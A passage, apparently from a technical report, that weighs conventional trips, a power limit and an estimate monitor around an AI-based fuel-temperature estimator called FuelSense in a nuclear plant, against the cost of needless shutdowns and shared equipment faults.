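| The estimate is 300°C too low and power control responds | The fuel reaches 1,500°C with no trip | Power stops at 105%, with the fuel near 1,245°C |
| A pipe blockage cuts flow below 60% | Trip may never come | Monitor rejects the estimate, and the trip comes when the coolant gets too hot |
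| Restart with unusually cold coolant | Needless trip and emergency cooling | Monitor rejects the estimate, and the plant keeps running |
| Simulator bias makes the estimate 80°C too low in a slow event that barely changes the other signals | Trip at 1,480°C instead of 1,400°C | The same |

The last row does not improve because every added measure relies either on a signal that hardly changes or on data that contain the bias. The plant would need measurements that expose the bias, or a wider safety margin. For example, lowering the trip setting from 1,400°C to 1,320°C would make the reactor trip at the right temperature despite an 80°C error.

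The high-flux trip is not in the table because the power limit acts first. The trip is still worth having in case the limit fails, as long as the two do not share a flux sensor.

### Costs and trade-offs

Each conventional trip can also act when nothing is wrong. Suppose the trips on pump speed, flux and coolant temperature each cause one needless shutdown in 50 years. Together they would add 0.06 shutdowns a year, or about one every 17 years. US plants had about 340 unexpected trips between 2016 and 2023, or roughly 0.45 per reactor a year, so this would be an increase of about 13%. The protection in the table seems to justify that increase, although each needless trip costs money and places a demand on the equipment that cools the reactor afterwards.

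Tighter limits make unnecessary trips more likely. A pump-speed trip at 90% would act sooner than one at 75%, but brief disturbances in the plant's electricity supply might set it off. Lowering the fuel-temperature trip to 1,320°C would reduce the margin above the normal temperature from 200°C to 120°C, leaving less room for ordinary transients and errors in the estimate.

Tight limits also remove much of the benefit of installing the AI. Suppose FuelSense would let the plant average 103% of its former power by finding spare margin that older methods miss. A limit of 105% would preserve this gain. Lowering the limit to 101% would lose at least two-thirds of the gain, while reducing the highest fuel temperature that a control error could cause by only 36°C. A cautious monitor would also reduce the benefit. If it rejected a quarter of the estimates in familiar conditions, the plant would fall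 back on conventional limits a quarter of the time.

Added equipment introduces its own faults. When several systems can command the same pump or valve, a device has to decide which command takes priority. The NRC expects safety commands to come first, but notes that some components have more than one safe state. For example, a valve may need to open in one accident and close in another. The systems share this priority device, so a defect in it could block both the AI-based system and its backup. Every extra system also needs testing, calibration and trained staff, and EPRI's review of digital events suggests that mistakes in this kind of work are a common source of shared failures.

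Given these drawbacks, a few simple measures are better than a large collection. For the example plant, the conventional trips and the power limit should probably come first, because they are easy to understand and do not depend on how the network learned. Independent displays come next, since the US policy requires them or an equally safe alternative. Separate networks and elaborate monitors are harder to justify as safety measures, although a written range check takes little effort to add.

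If the conventional trips eventually covered every event that FuelSense covers, the network would add little to the trip system except another source of needless shutdowns. The plant might then do better to use the network only for control within the power limit or to advise the operators.
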